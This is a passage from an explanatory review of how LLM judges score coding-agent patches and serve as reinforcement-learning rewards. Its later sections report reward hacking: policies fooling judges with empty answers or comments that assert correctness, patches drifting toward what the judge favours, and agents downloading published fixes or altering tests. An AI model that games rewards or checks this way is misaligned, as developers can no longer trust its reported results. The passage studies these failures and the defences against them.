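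Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and not sharing error rates if the values differ. Shared error rates can still give a wrong result when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the difference between the two values of *J* was small enough to be due to chance, but correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically level.

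Error rates may change even more when a judge moves from a benchmark to everyday development. OpenHands (2026) reports this for *critics*, models trained to score an agent's attempts. Critics trained only on benchmark data had an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48 at predicting outcomes in real use, slightly worse than guessing. Training on whether people merged the agent's pull requests raised the AUC to 0.58. But people can reject a working patch for many reasons, so these figures don't measure correctness alone.

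### Checking a sample from both versions

A *paired audit* doesn't rely on old error rates. The developer picks issues at random, finds out whether each version's patch is correct, and averages the differences. The judge assesses both versions on all the issues, and its verdicts can make this average more precise. With *D̄* as the average true difference on the audited issues and *Z̄* as the average judged difference, the estimate is:

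*D̄*(audited) + λ(*Z̄*(all) − *Z̄*(audited))

The term in brackets adjusts for luck in which issues the developer picked. If the judge's scores show a larger gain on the audited issues than on the full set, the sample probably overstates the new version's gain, and the formula lowers the estimate. The method, PPI++, chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. Even if the judge's scores are consistently biased toward one version, the bias affects both parts of the bracket equally on average and cancels out.

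The audit still takes a lot of labelling, and using the judge barely reduces that work. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, auditing 80 issues required labels for 160 patches. The 95% interval for the difference between versions was 14.9 points wide using the labels alone and 14.2 points wide using both the labels and the judge, or about 5% narrower. These intervals contained the true difference about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for intervals based only on the judge. With 20 audited issues, that 94% fell to about 90%.

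The saving is small because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same issues. Only the issues where their results differ help determine which is better, and the judges did worse on those than on the rest. In the study's planning example, two versions attempt 300 issues, differ by 5 points overall, and get different results on a quarter of the issues. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need to audit about 217 issues without a judge and 202 with one. Even this small saving assumes a more informative judge than the three that assessed patches.

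A developer who wants to know which version will do better on future issues needs even more labeled pairs, about 778 without the judge and 613 with it. A benchmark with a few hundred issues is too small to settle such a close comparison.

The study could take its audit labels from test results. In a project without tests, people would have to review both patches for every audited issue, and Google's engineers often disagreed about such patches even when they had the accepted fix.

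Rerunning the judge on old labelled patches takes less work than labelling the new agent's patches. It can show whether the judge has changed, for instance after a provider updates the model, but not whether the new agent's patches are harder to judge.

### Judges that see the reference patch

Nobody seems to have tested whether false acceptance also rises with an agent's ability when the judge is given the reference patch. Ugare and Chandra's random sample came from a single agent, and Zeng and colleagues published one score for each set of patches instead of one for each agent. Yadavally and colleagues tested a judge that was given the maintainers' tests on patches by four agents, and its accuracy ranged from 66% to 76%. But different base rates could account for some of that range, and they tested the judge that was given the reference patch on only one agent's patches.

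A reference fix should help a judge catch some of the mistakes that strong agents make, such as fixing only one of two faulty functions. It helps less when the candidate patch takes a different approach and the bug is in how the new code interacts with the rest of the project.

GPT-5.5's verdicts suggest that its false acceptance rate would rise with an agent's ability, but less than that of the reference-free judges. It accepted 23% of the failed patches that most of those judges had accepted, but only 3% of those that all three had rejected. Suppose most of the reference-free judges accept 20% of a weak agent's failed patches and 80% of a strong agent's, and all three reject the rest. If GPT-5.5's rates held, it would accept about 7% of the weak agent's failed patches and 19% of the strong agent's, a rise of 12 points compared with 60 for the majority of reference-free judges.

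This calculation is rough because GPT-5.5 was also given the tests, and its sample left out failed patches that exactly one judge had accepted. A direct test would be fairly easy because the reference patches are public, as are the patches and test results for all 35 agents.

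## How is the verdict used as a training reward?

In training, developers can use a judge's scores to choose examples for a model to imitate or to reward the model's own attempts. The judge scores patches in both cases, but its mistakes affect the model differently.

### Picking examples to imitate

The simpler method is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*:

1. An agent attempts many issues, and a program saves the full record of each attempt, including every command, every edit and the final patch.
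2. The judge scores each final patch.
3. The program keeps the attempts with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. The model trains to reproduce the remaining records.

The model imitates any wrong patches that the judge accepted, as well as faults that the judge never assessed. For example, an agent may run twenty useless searches before it finds the right fix. A judge that sees only the patch will still score the attempt highly, so the model will learn the useless searches too.

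### Rewarding every attempt

In reinforcement learning, the policy makes new attempts throughout training, and the judge scores all of them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used method for updating the policy from these scores. Older methods train a second large model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need this second model because it compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same problem.

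For each issue, the policy makes a group of G attempts and the judge scores the final patches r₁ to r_G. A program then converts each score into an *advantage*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / *σ*

Here *r̄* is the average of the group's scores and *σ* is their standard deviation. Training makes every token the policy wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An advantage further from zero changes these probabilities more, up to a limit that stops one update from changing the policy too much.

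Suppose a policy writes four patches for the `parse_duration` issue, and the first two are correct. A good judge scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the first patch's advantage is (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.354, or about 1.13. The table also shows what happens if the judge wrongly gives the third patch 0.9.

| Patch | Correct? | Good judge's score | Advantage | Score with one mistake | Advantage |
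|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 1.13 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.1 | −1.72 |

After the mistake, training reinforces the wrong third patch as strongly as the best correct one. The mistake also affects patches the judge scored properly. The correct second patch still scores 0.8, but its advantage falls by more than half because the group's average has risen.

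A false rejection does similar harm. If the judge instead gives the correct second patch 0.1 and scores the others properly, that patch's advantage is −0.67 and the wrong third patch's is −0.37, so training discourages the correct fix more than the wrong one. If the verdict were used only for filtering, the same mistake would just waste an attempt.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify tiny differences between scores. Suppose all four patches are wrong and the judge scores them 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.08. The first patch's advantage is then 1.41, more than any patch received from the good judge above. This is useful if the first patch is closer to a fix, but if the judge's scores vary by a few hundredths from one run to the next, the policy learns from noise.

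Test results avoid that problem, but all four rewards in such a group are zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the issue.

### Why a judge with many errors can still help

The judge's random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of groups. If a judge gives only 1 or 0, and accepts 80% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones, a correct patch earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.4. Any single group may move the policy in the wrong direction, but the average update still favours correct patches. This update is weaker than it would be with a perfect judge, so training needs more attempts to make the same progress.

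This depends on the judge's mistakes being unrelated to anything the policy can learn to do. If the judge always accepts a certain kind of wrong patch, the mistaken rewards add up instead of cancelling, and the policy will write more patches of that kind. The next section covers this problem.

### The first reward was text similarity

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) used an early reward based on the reference patch, computed from text similarity rather than a language model's verdict. The policy received an issue and the full contents of several files, and wrote its edits in a single response. The reward was −1 if the edits had the wrong format, and otherwise the `difflib` similarity between the candidate and the reference patch, from 0 to 1. This required neither tests nor an environment, so the researchers could draw on about 11 million merged pull requests, from which they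 selected fixes for reported bugs.

The training run on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, lasted 1,600 steps, each using 32 issues with 16 attempts per issue. The trained model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters.

However, the 41.0% also depends on the system writing 500 patches for each issue and choosing one partly by running tests that the model had also written. Another comparison better isolates the effect of training by giving each model the right files and letting it write one patch. The trained model solved 34.8% of issues, compared with 29.6% for a version of Llama fine-tuned on examples and 5.4% for the original Llama. The original wrote correctly formatted edits only 12.2% of the time, so formatting errors explain much of its low score.

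Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 for anything else. Real fixes are too varied to match exactly, so the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. The similarity reward produced a model that was better at repairs because it gave partial credit.

A wrong patch can get more partial credit than a correct one. In the earlier example, the faulty `if x <= n:` was more similar to the reference line than the correct `if n > x:`. If these were the only two attempts in a group, GRPO would give the faulty line an advantage of 1 and the correct line −1. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage fixes that work in a different way. The policy improved anyway, probably because most wrong patches differ from the reference by far more than one symbol.

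### What replaced it

Much of the later work on coding agents bases the reward on test results. *SWE-Master* (2026), for instance, gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *SWE-World* (2026) covers projects whose tests exist but can't be run. Its reward model reads the test code and the candidate patch and writes a simulated test report, then a verdict.

For an issue without tests, the closest successor to a text-similarity reward is a score from a model that compares the candidate patch with the reference fix. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on NVIDIA's models, the model Kimi-Dev-72B scored how similar a patch was in meaning to the reference. This reward worked better than one based on text similarity.

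Text similarity still helped choose the training data for those models. For three of the four source collections, the researchers sampled eight patches per issue. They used an issue for fine-tuning if at least four of its patches had a similarity above 0.5 to the reference. They saved harder issues for reinforcement learning if at least one patch had some similarity. An issue whose correct fixes look nothing like the reference could therefore be excluded before the judge scored any patch for it.

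### Filtering with Dockerless

Zeng and colleagues ran the fullest test of a reference-conditioned judge in training. Their judge, Dockerless, investigates questions about the repository before it scores a patch. They used it for both filtering and reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B, the same small model they had built the judge from.

For filtering, they collected 16,000 attempts at issues from the collection by Badertdinov and colleagues. The agent worked in a plain Linux system that contained the repository but not the project's libraries or test set-up. Dockerless scored each final patch twice, and the researchers averaged the scores and kept the 4,000 attempts with the highest averages. They then compared several sets of training data by the share of issues that the resulting model solved. SWE-bench Multilingual covers languages other than Python:

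| Training data | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| All 16,000 attempts | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| 4,000 chosen at random | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| 4,000 made in full project environments | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |
| 4,000 chosen by Dockerless | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |

Training on unfiltered attempts did not help on any of the three benchmarks. The set filtered by the judge's scores beat a random set of the same size from the same pool by 2.4, 3.4 and 3.3 points, which is fairly good evidence that the scores were informative.

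The comparison with full project environments is harder to interpret because the agent could use the project's own libraries and test tools there. The data therefore differs in how the agent worked as well as in how the researchers selected it. To isolate the judge's effect, they would have had to run the tests on the same 16,000 attempts and keep 4,000 that passed.

Although the overall scores are similar, the results also differ by language. Models trained on attempts from full environments scored 7.0 points higher on Rust and 13.3 points higher on C. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to compiler error messages, which the agent could see only in a full environment. If they are right, a better judge would not close these gaps.

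The 4,000 attempts are the highest-scoring overall, not the best for each issue. Easy issues may have supplied most of them, since agents succeed on those more often. Keeping the best attempt at each issue would cover more kinds of fault but would probably include more wrong patches.

### Reinforcement learning with Dockerless

Zeng and colleagues then continued from the model trained on the 4,000 filtered attempts. For each issue, the policy made eight attempts. Dockerless scored every patch twice, and GRPO used the average. Training ran for 50 steps. They repeated this with two other rewards, the score from the DeepSWE Verifier and the result of running the tests:

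| Model | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (after filtering) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Trained with DeepSWE Verifier rewards | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Trained with Dockerless rewards | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Trained with test rewards | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Training with the judge and training with tests produced similar final scores, and the paper concludes that the two methods match. However, all the models started from the same baseline, and their scores changed very little. Dockerless rewards added 1.4 points on Verified and 2.3 on Multilingual, and lost 0.1 on Pro. Test rewards added 1.8, 3.6 and 0.4. On Multilingual, the gain from the judge was therefore about two thirds of the gain from tests.

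On Verified, the starting model solved 303 of the 500 issues, the model trained with Dockerless solved 310, and the one trained with tests solved 312. If two versions of a model get different results on a fifth of the issues, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The gain on Verified and the gap between the two rewards could therefore both be due to chance. The model trained with tests scored higher on all three benchmarks, which suggests that test rewards are somewhat better, but measuring the difference would require much longer training.

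The result on Pro looks slightly better when the agent also has to work in the plain Linux system during evaluation. In that setting, reinforcement learning with Dockerless raised the score from 29.4% to 30.6% on Pro, from 52.0% to 53.8% on Verified and from 41.0% to 42.3% on Multilingual. These gains are also small, but this evaluation is closer to working on a project that nobody can run.

The comparison with test rewards again changes two things at once, because the policy trained with tests also worked in full project environments. Comparing Dockerless with the DeepSWE Verifier is cleaner, since the policy worked in the plain system with either judge. Training with the DeepSWE Verifier didn't improve results on any benchmark, so training with a weaker judge can leave the policy no better. According to Shum and colleagues, this verifier reads the agent's working record and the patch. It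 therefore probably didn't see the reference fix, which may explain part of Dockerless's advantage.

Scoring with Dockerless took only 7.2% of the total time per attempt, and each training step had to wait for its slowest attempts anyway.

This pipeline ran no tests while it filtered attempts or trained the policy, but the judge had learned from execution labels. The policy's training issues also came from a collection in which every task has working tests. Such issues are probably clearer and better maintained than average. Nobody has yet shown the same gains on issues from projects that have no tests.

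### Good at choosing, bad at training

Reference-free judges can also serve as rewards, but the work on SWE-RM shows that they need more than the ability to pick the best of several attempts. Shum and colleagues trained two early judges, A and B, that read an agent's full record and patch. Using a judge to pick the best of 32 attempts at every issue raised the share of issues solved by 4.7 points with one judge and 4.5 with the other. When the judges were used as rewards, training with judge A improved the policy steadily, while training with judge B became unstable and collapsed.

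Reinforcement learning uses every attempt's score, while picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest. Judge A's AUC was 0.095 higher than judge B's, so judge A less often gave a wrong attempt more reward than a correct one.

Judge A was also better calibrated, with an *expected calibration error* about one third as large. To calculate this error, the researchers sorted the scores into ten bands, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compared the average score in each band with the share of its attempts that were correct. The error is the average gap, with bands that contain more attempts counting for more. If attempts in one band score 0.85 on average but only 60% are correct, that band's gap is 0.25.

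According to the paper, a judge with inflated scores gives the policy too much reward. An appendix derives that a perfectly calibrated judge would produce the same updates, on average, as the true labels.

That derivation can't hold in general. If half of all attempts are correct and a judge gives every attempt 0.5, the judge is perfectly calibrated, but all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. Calibration is useful only if the judge can also tell correct attempts from wrong ones.

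GRPO also removes some calibration errors by itself, because it subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform shift or scaling. If the first two of four patches are correct and the others wrong, scores of 0.59, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.51 are badly calibrated, but they produce exactly the same advantages as 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Uneven errors, such as inflated scores for long patches only, remain harmful.

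Judge A was better on both properties, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The judges also trained on different data. Each had 20,000 examples, but two thirds of judge A's were successful attempts, compared with only a fifth of judge B's. Judge A's examples came from several models and several collections, while judge B's came from one collection and from a model other than the one under evaluation. The collapse shows that success at picking the best attempt is a poor guide to a judge's value in training, but it doesn't show which fault caused the collapse.

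### Adding the judge's score to the test result

The final SWE-RM judge learned from about 100,000 attempts with execution labels. Shum and colleagues tried it as the only reward and in combination with tests. With *s* as the judge's score between 0 and 1, the combined reward was:

- 1 + *s* if the tests passed
- *s* if the agent finished but the tests failed
- −0.5 + *s* if the agent did not finish

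A passing attempt never gets less reward than a failing one under this rule, so the judge mainly ranks attempts with the same test result. When every attempt in a group fails, the scores still differ, so the policy can learn from them.

The combined reward brought a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for test results alone. With the judge alone, the policy improved faster at first but ended up behind. Shum and colleagues also measured the trained policies on other benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks in a command line:

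| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated judge only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

On these benchmarks, the judge alone did about as well as tests alone. This is the more relevant result for projects without tests, and it is encouraging because the judge saw no reference patch. The poorly calibrated judge in the last row was trained on only 5,000 examples and was also worse at telling correct attempts from wrong ones, so calibration is again not the only difference.

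The tests already separate passing attempts from failing ones, so the judge's AUC can't explain why combining the judge with tests beats tests alone. The gain probably comes from the judge's ability to distinguish failing attempts that are nearly correct from those that are far off, which neither AUC nor calibration measures.

The more recent *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the reference patch for this purpose, with the policy itself as the judge. After a group of attempts, the same model read the issue, the reference patch and shortened records of two attempts that had both failed the tests, then chose the attempt that had made more progress. The model never saw the reference while attempting the issue.

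A standard statistical method converted these choices into a ranking, and each failed attempt received a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15. A passing attempt received 1, so a failed attempt always scored lower. After 400 training steps, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32.1% using test rewards only. A 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 34.4% to 35.5% after 270 steps.

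Wu and colleagues also tried random bonuses of the same size with the smaller model. After 270 steps, it solved 33.2% of issues with bonuses based on the comparisons, 30.9% with random bonuses and 31.0% with none. So the ranking seems to have helped, not just the variation in rewards among failed attempts. They did not test the judge without the reference patch, so it is unclear how much the reference contributed.

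Both combinations need runnable tests, so they can improve training on projects that have tests, but they don't replace the missing verdict on projects that have none.

### Judging four attempts against each other

R4P, the judge from Xu and colleagues that reads four candidate patches side by side, needs neither a reference patch nor the agent's record. The other candidates partly take the place of a reference. If one patch crashes when a dictionary value is missing and another handles that case, the contrast makes the fault easier to notice, but this doesn't help when all four patches share a mistake.

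Comparing patches improved accuracy even before any training. The underlying model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was right on 55.9% of patches when it judged them one at a time and 61.9% in groups of four. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain partly to fewer false acceptances.

They then trained the judge itself with GRPO, using test-labelled patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for 2,438 issues. The reward was the fraction of the four patches that the judge classified correctly, so three right answers gave a reward of 0.75. A judge that guesses is right half the time on a single patch but rarely on all four. When they rewarded the judge for single patches instead, training was highly unstable.

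The trained judge, R4P, reached 72.2% accuracy on 1,340 patches from four agents, about half of them correct. GPT-5 scored 76.2% with the same kind of prompt. R4P classified all four patches correctly in 41.8% of groups.

Despite these errors, R4P's verdicts worked as a reward. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B as a simple agent called Mini-SE, which can search and edit code but can't run it. During training, Mini-SE made eight attempts at each issue and received a reward of 1 for each patch that R4P accepted and 0 for the others. In under 300 steps, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that it solved rose from 16.2% to 26.2%. When the trained agent wrote 16 patches per issue and R4P chose one, the share rose to 32.8%.

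Mini-SE's 10-point gain with R4P is much larger than the gains from reinforcement learning with Dockerless, even though R4P wasn't given a reference fix. That doesn't show R4P is the better reward, because Mini-SE started from a far lower score than Qwen3.5-9B, which could already solve about 60% of the issues, and trained for longer. Xu and colleagues also don't report a version of Mini-SE trained on test results, so their experiment doesn't show how much the judge's mistakes reduced the gain.

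The score on real tests rose with the judge's rewards throughout the run, so there was no sign that the policy was learning to earn higher rewards without fixing more issues. But R4P did not change during training, and Xu and colleagues warn that a fixed judge may become less reliable as the policy improves. *DeepSeekMath* describes a remedy in which the judge is continually retrained on the policy's latest attempts, mixed with 10% of older data. The new attempts need correct labels, which people would have to supply in a project without tests.

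## Can training teach an agent to fool the judge?

Researchers measure a judge's error rates on a fixed set of patches, but during reinforcement learning, each update makes high-scoring kinds of patch more common. A judge that wrongly accepts a rare kind of patch can do well on the fixed set and still fail as a reward, because training can make that kind of patch common.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of correct patches, 95% of wrong patches that stop a crash but return a wrong result, and 40% of other wrong patches. If one patch in 100 is of the crash-stopping kind, correcting the judge's flaw would raise its accuracy by less than one percentage point. But in training, these patches earn an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.8 for correct ones, so the agent learns to write more of them.

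*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tests which flaws a policy finds first. Let *N* be the number of attempts in a training step, *p* the share of attempts with a certain flaw, and *f* the share of those that the judge accepts. Attempts with that flaw then earn about *Npf* false rewards per step, which the paper calls the flaw's *exposure*. Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained a small model on mathematics problems, and other models judged its answers against reference answers. The small model almost never gave the 14 known kinds of empty answer that can fool such judges, so they first taught it to give each kind occasionally.

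The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the flaw it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. In just 6 of them, that flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often. A judge's overall accuracy did not reliably predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge was more accurate than the model it had been trained from (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original model.

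All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Few attempts at a hard problem earn a reward, so a false acceptance stands out from its group and gets an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem. The same could happen with issues that a coding agent rarely solves.

### Error, drift and text aimed at the judge

A judge may accept a wrong patch because it misread a library call, so a false acceptance doesn't show that the policy has learned to exploit the judge. If the policy can't learn to cause a mistake, the mistake mostly slows training down.

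*Drift* is more serious. The policy still tries to fix the issue, but its patches gradually take on features that the judge favours, whether or not the code works. With a reference-conditioned judge, for instance, patches might share the reference's structure but miss an important detail. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes drift in a system that repeatedly revised an agent to improve its results. The share of the agent's reasoning that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the whole gain came from wording that suited the judge, and the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

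A policy can also learn to add text that does nothing except influence the verdict, such as a comment asserting that the patch is correct. Such comments already made judges more lenient in the experiments on contest programs. A program can delete the comments and have the judge score the patch again to measure how much they changed the score. Drift is harder to remove because it is in the code itself.

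### Why the Qwen team wants to keep rebuilding the verifier

*The Verification Horizon* evaluates rewards for coding agents by three criteria. *Scalability* is whether the reward takes few enough resources to produce for large-scale training. *Faithfulness* is how fully it reflects the user's intention, and *robustness* is whether it stays faithful on unusual inputs and as the policy gets better at earning it. According to the paper, tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user wants. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but can't review enough attempts. Model judges are scalable and faithful but not robust.

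The paper's evidence against model judges comes from judging web pages. One judge scored pages from their source code and screenshots, using a checklist of about 26 items per task. It ranked eight models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of head-to-head comparisons. The low agreement matters for training because GRPO compares individual attempts.

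When the team used such static judges as rewards, the policy learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its scores. The team also tried a judge that assessed recordings of a program clicking and typing on each page in a browser. Training with this judge gave higher test scores, and the length of the code stayed stable. However, this method requires running the page, so it can't be used for a project that nobody can run. A patch judge could use the length of the reference patch as a guide, but another correct fix might need far more code than the reference.

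The paper argues that no fixed reward stays useful as the policy improves, so developers must keep rebuilding the verifier. This is plausible, and the studies of mathematics below support it. But the paper's own experiments mostly compare a better verifier with a worse one, so they don't show how quickly a good verifier becomes outdated.

### Copying the published fix

An agent can also earn a reward by finding the maintainers' fix instead of solving the issue itself. The Qwen team reviewed attempts by one of its models at training tasks based on public pull requests. The team had already removed later changes from the repositories' histories and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. The model still retrieved a copy of the solution in 4.32% of attempts, for example by downloading the original pull request's changes. Of these attempts, 72.34% passed the tests, compared with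 59.99% of all attempts.

That difference doesn't prove that copying caused the higher success rate, since published fixes may be easier to find for some kinds of issues. Other shortcuts were associated with lower success rates. When the agent altered tests or their expected results, for instance, 47.29% of its attempts passed.

A judge that compares patches with the reference fix would probably reward copying that fix even more reliably than tests do, because a copied patch is identical or nearly identical to the reference. Even a perfect judge of functional equivalence would have to accept the copy, and nothing in the patch shows whether the agent worked out the fix or downloaded it.

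Graded scores could make this worse. Suppose a judge gives a copied fix 0.99, an independent correct fix 0.80, and two wrong patches 0.20 and 0.10. GRPO then gives the copy an advantage of 1.23 and the independent fix only 0.73. With test results as the reward, both would get an advantage of 1. Training with the judge would therefore favour copying over solving the issue, although nobody seems to have measured this effect.

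The danger is greatest with public pull requests, which are also the easiest source of reference patches. A company's private fixes aren't on the web, but an agent might still find one in the repository's history or in a newer copy of the package. The problem extends beyond Qwen's models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that current coding models from several developers exploit weaknesses in their tasks, though they differ in how often they do it and how far they go.

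One way to detect copying is to include a task that no honest attempt could pass. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents that had read the answer key scored 100% on all six sets of tasks, while honest runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The researchers noticed the cheating because those agents had passed a task that was accidentally impossible. An arbitrary detail in a reference patch, such as an unusual variable name, could also reveal copying if the agent reproduced it.

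The Qwen team's main defence was a *behaviour monitor*, which checked the agent's commands, network use and edits for known shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. After each period of training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts and added them to the list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks, and the last row is the sum of the other two:

| Share of issues | Without monitor | With monitor |
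|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total fell, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the unmonitored model. However, the same monitor counted the shortcuts for the table, so any it missed count as honest solutions. The team didn't compare the updated list with a fixed one, a comparison that would have directly tested its argument for rebuilding the verifier.

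The reward in this experiment came from tests, but monitoring should also work with a model judge because it depends on the agent's record rather than the patch. Someone has to keep that record, because a judge that receives only the patch cannot detect copying.

### Exploited judges in mathematics

The clearest cases of a policy exploiting a reference-conditioned judge come from mathematics. The judge receives a problem, the correct answer and the policy's answer, and decides whether the two answers match. This should be easier than comparing patches, because most answers are short and there are few ways to write a correct one.

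Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, checked maths answers with fixed rules, then had a small model recheck those that the rules rejected. With an ordinary model as the second judge, the policy reached 57.3% on a group of benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using rules alone. Training the judge on labelled answers improved its precision and recall. But after about 450 training iterations with this judge, the policy's rewards rose sharply while its real success fell, because it had learned to give answers with no mathematical content that the judge accepted. Its best benchmark score before that point was only 55.6%.

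*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse with a much larger judge, of 72 billion parameters. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no solution, but the judge kept accepting them. Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor majority voting was a reliable defence.

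In Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, the judge was a reward model with 89.4% accuracy on a benchmark. When it stayed fixed, its rewards rose to nearly the maximum around step 120, and the policy's accuracy on a set of test problems fell from 58% to below 52%. The researchers also tried retraining the judge at every step. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
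|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed rules | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed judge | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Retrained judge | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Training with the fixed judge left both models far worse than before. Retraining the judge prevented this, but its accuracy on its own benchmark stayed at about 89.7%. The benchmark evidently didn't contain the kinds of answers the models had learned to give.

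Later verifiers avoid many of the known flaws. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 answer openings with no content, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. In a separate test, the resulting judges accepted almost none of the empty answers and still agreed closely with people on ordinary ones. But that test used a fixed list of flaws, and a policy in training may find others.

Another change was to have the judge give its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with such a judge, the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of a stronger model's throughout training. They suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict. Skipping the reasoning may not suit patch judges, however, because they seem to benefit from reasoning carefully about code.

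Stronger general models also help. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the correct verdict on 95.24% of 168 difficult answers. But in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same model was only a partial defence when it graded medical and science answers against rubrics. Its rewards, unlike GPT-4o mini's, closely followed the scores of a stronger panel of judges, but the panel still rejected 15% to 28% of the rubric points for which the policy had newly gained credit. Newer judges aren't always safe either. Among 2026 models, Lyu and colleagues found one that accepted almost none of the 14 kinds of empty answer and another that accepted one kind on 85% of problems.

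These results may not carry over fully to patches. An empty patch is easy to detect, and a program can reject a patch that won't apply or compile. But the policy also has far more ways to make a broken patch look right than it does with a wrong short answer.

### Were the coding runs long enough?

The best evidence against these worries is that the policy trained with Dockerless did better on held-out tests, which it couldn't have done just by fooling the judge. This rules out a collapse in that run, but the policy could still have learned some ways to fool the judge alongside real skills. Detecting this would require comparing the judge's scores with test results on the same attempts throughout training, which Zeng and colleagues don't report doing.

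The run also lasted only 50 steps. The fixed judge in *Cooper* failed around step 120, and the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment failed after about 450 steps. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy earned rewards based on a model's answers to questions about the policy's work. The policy improved strongly at first, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers kept training it long after it had stopped improving.

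The runs can't be compared fairly by number of steps alone, because they differ in how many attempts each step includes. A rough alternative is to compare exposure, the number of times the judge wrongly rewards a flaw. The published settings suggest that the Dockerless policy made 512 attempts per step, eight for each of 64 issues. Suppose one patch in 1,000 has a flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time. The judge would wrongly reward that flaw about 0.5 times per step, or 23 times over the whole run if the flaw became no more common. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the judge had wrongly rewarded a flaw between 234 and 804 times before exploitation began.

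If 5% of patches had the flaw, it would produce about 23 false rewards per step and more than 1,000 over the run. So the 50 steps were probably enough to reveal a common flaw but not a rare one. This estimate is only approximate because it applies figures from a small mathematics model to a coding agent.

Longer coding runs are somewhat reassuring. Success on real tests rose along with R4P's rewards for nearly 300 steps, and *SWE-World* describes its training with simulated test reports as stable. Shum and colleagues saw a collapse with one of their early judges, but that judge's general inaccuracy could explain the collapse even if the agent did not learn to fool it.

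### Which defences have evidence behind them?

**Comparing judged reward with true success** is the basic way to detect exploitation. Huang and colleagues noticed the collapse by having GPT-4o check answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. For patches, developers could sample attempts from projects that have tests and run those tests. A sample of 100 failed patches per check would usually be enough to detect a rise in false acceptances from 20% to 40%.

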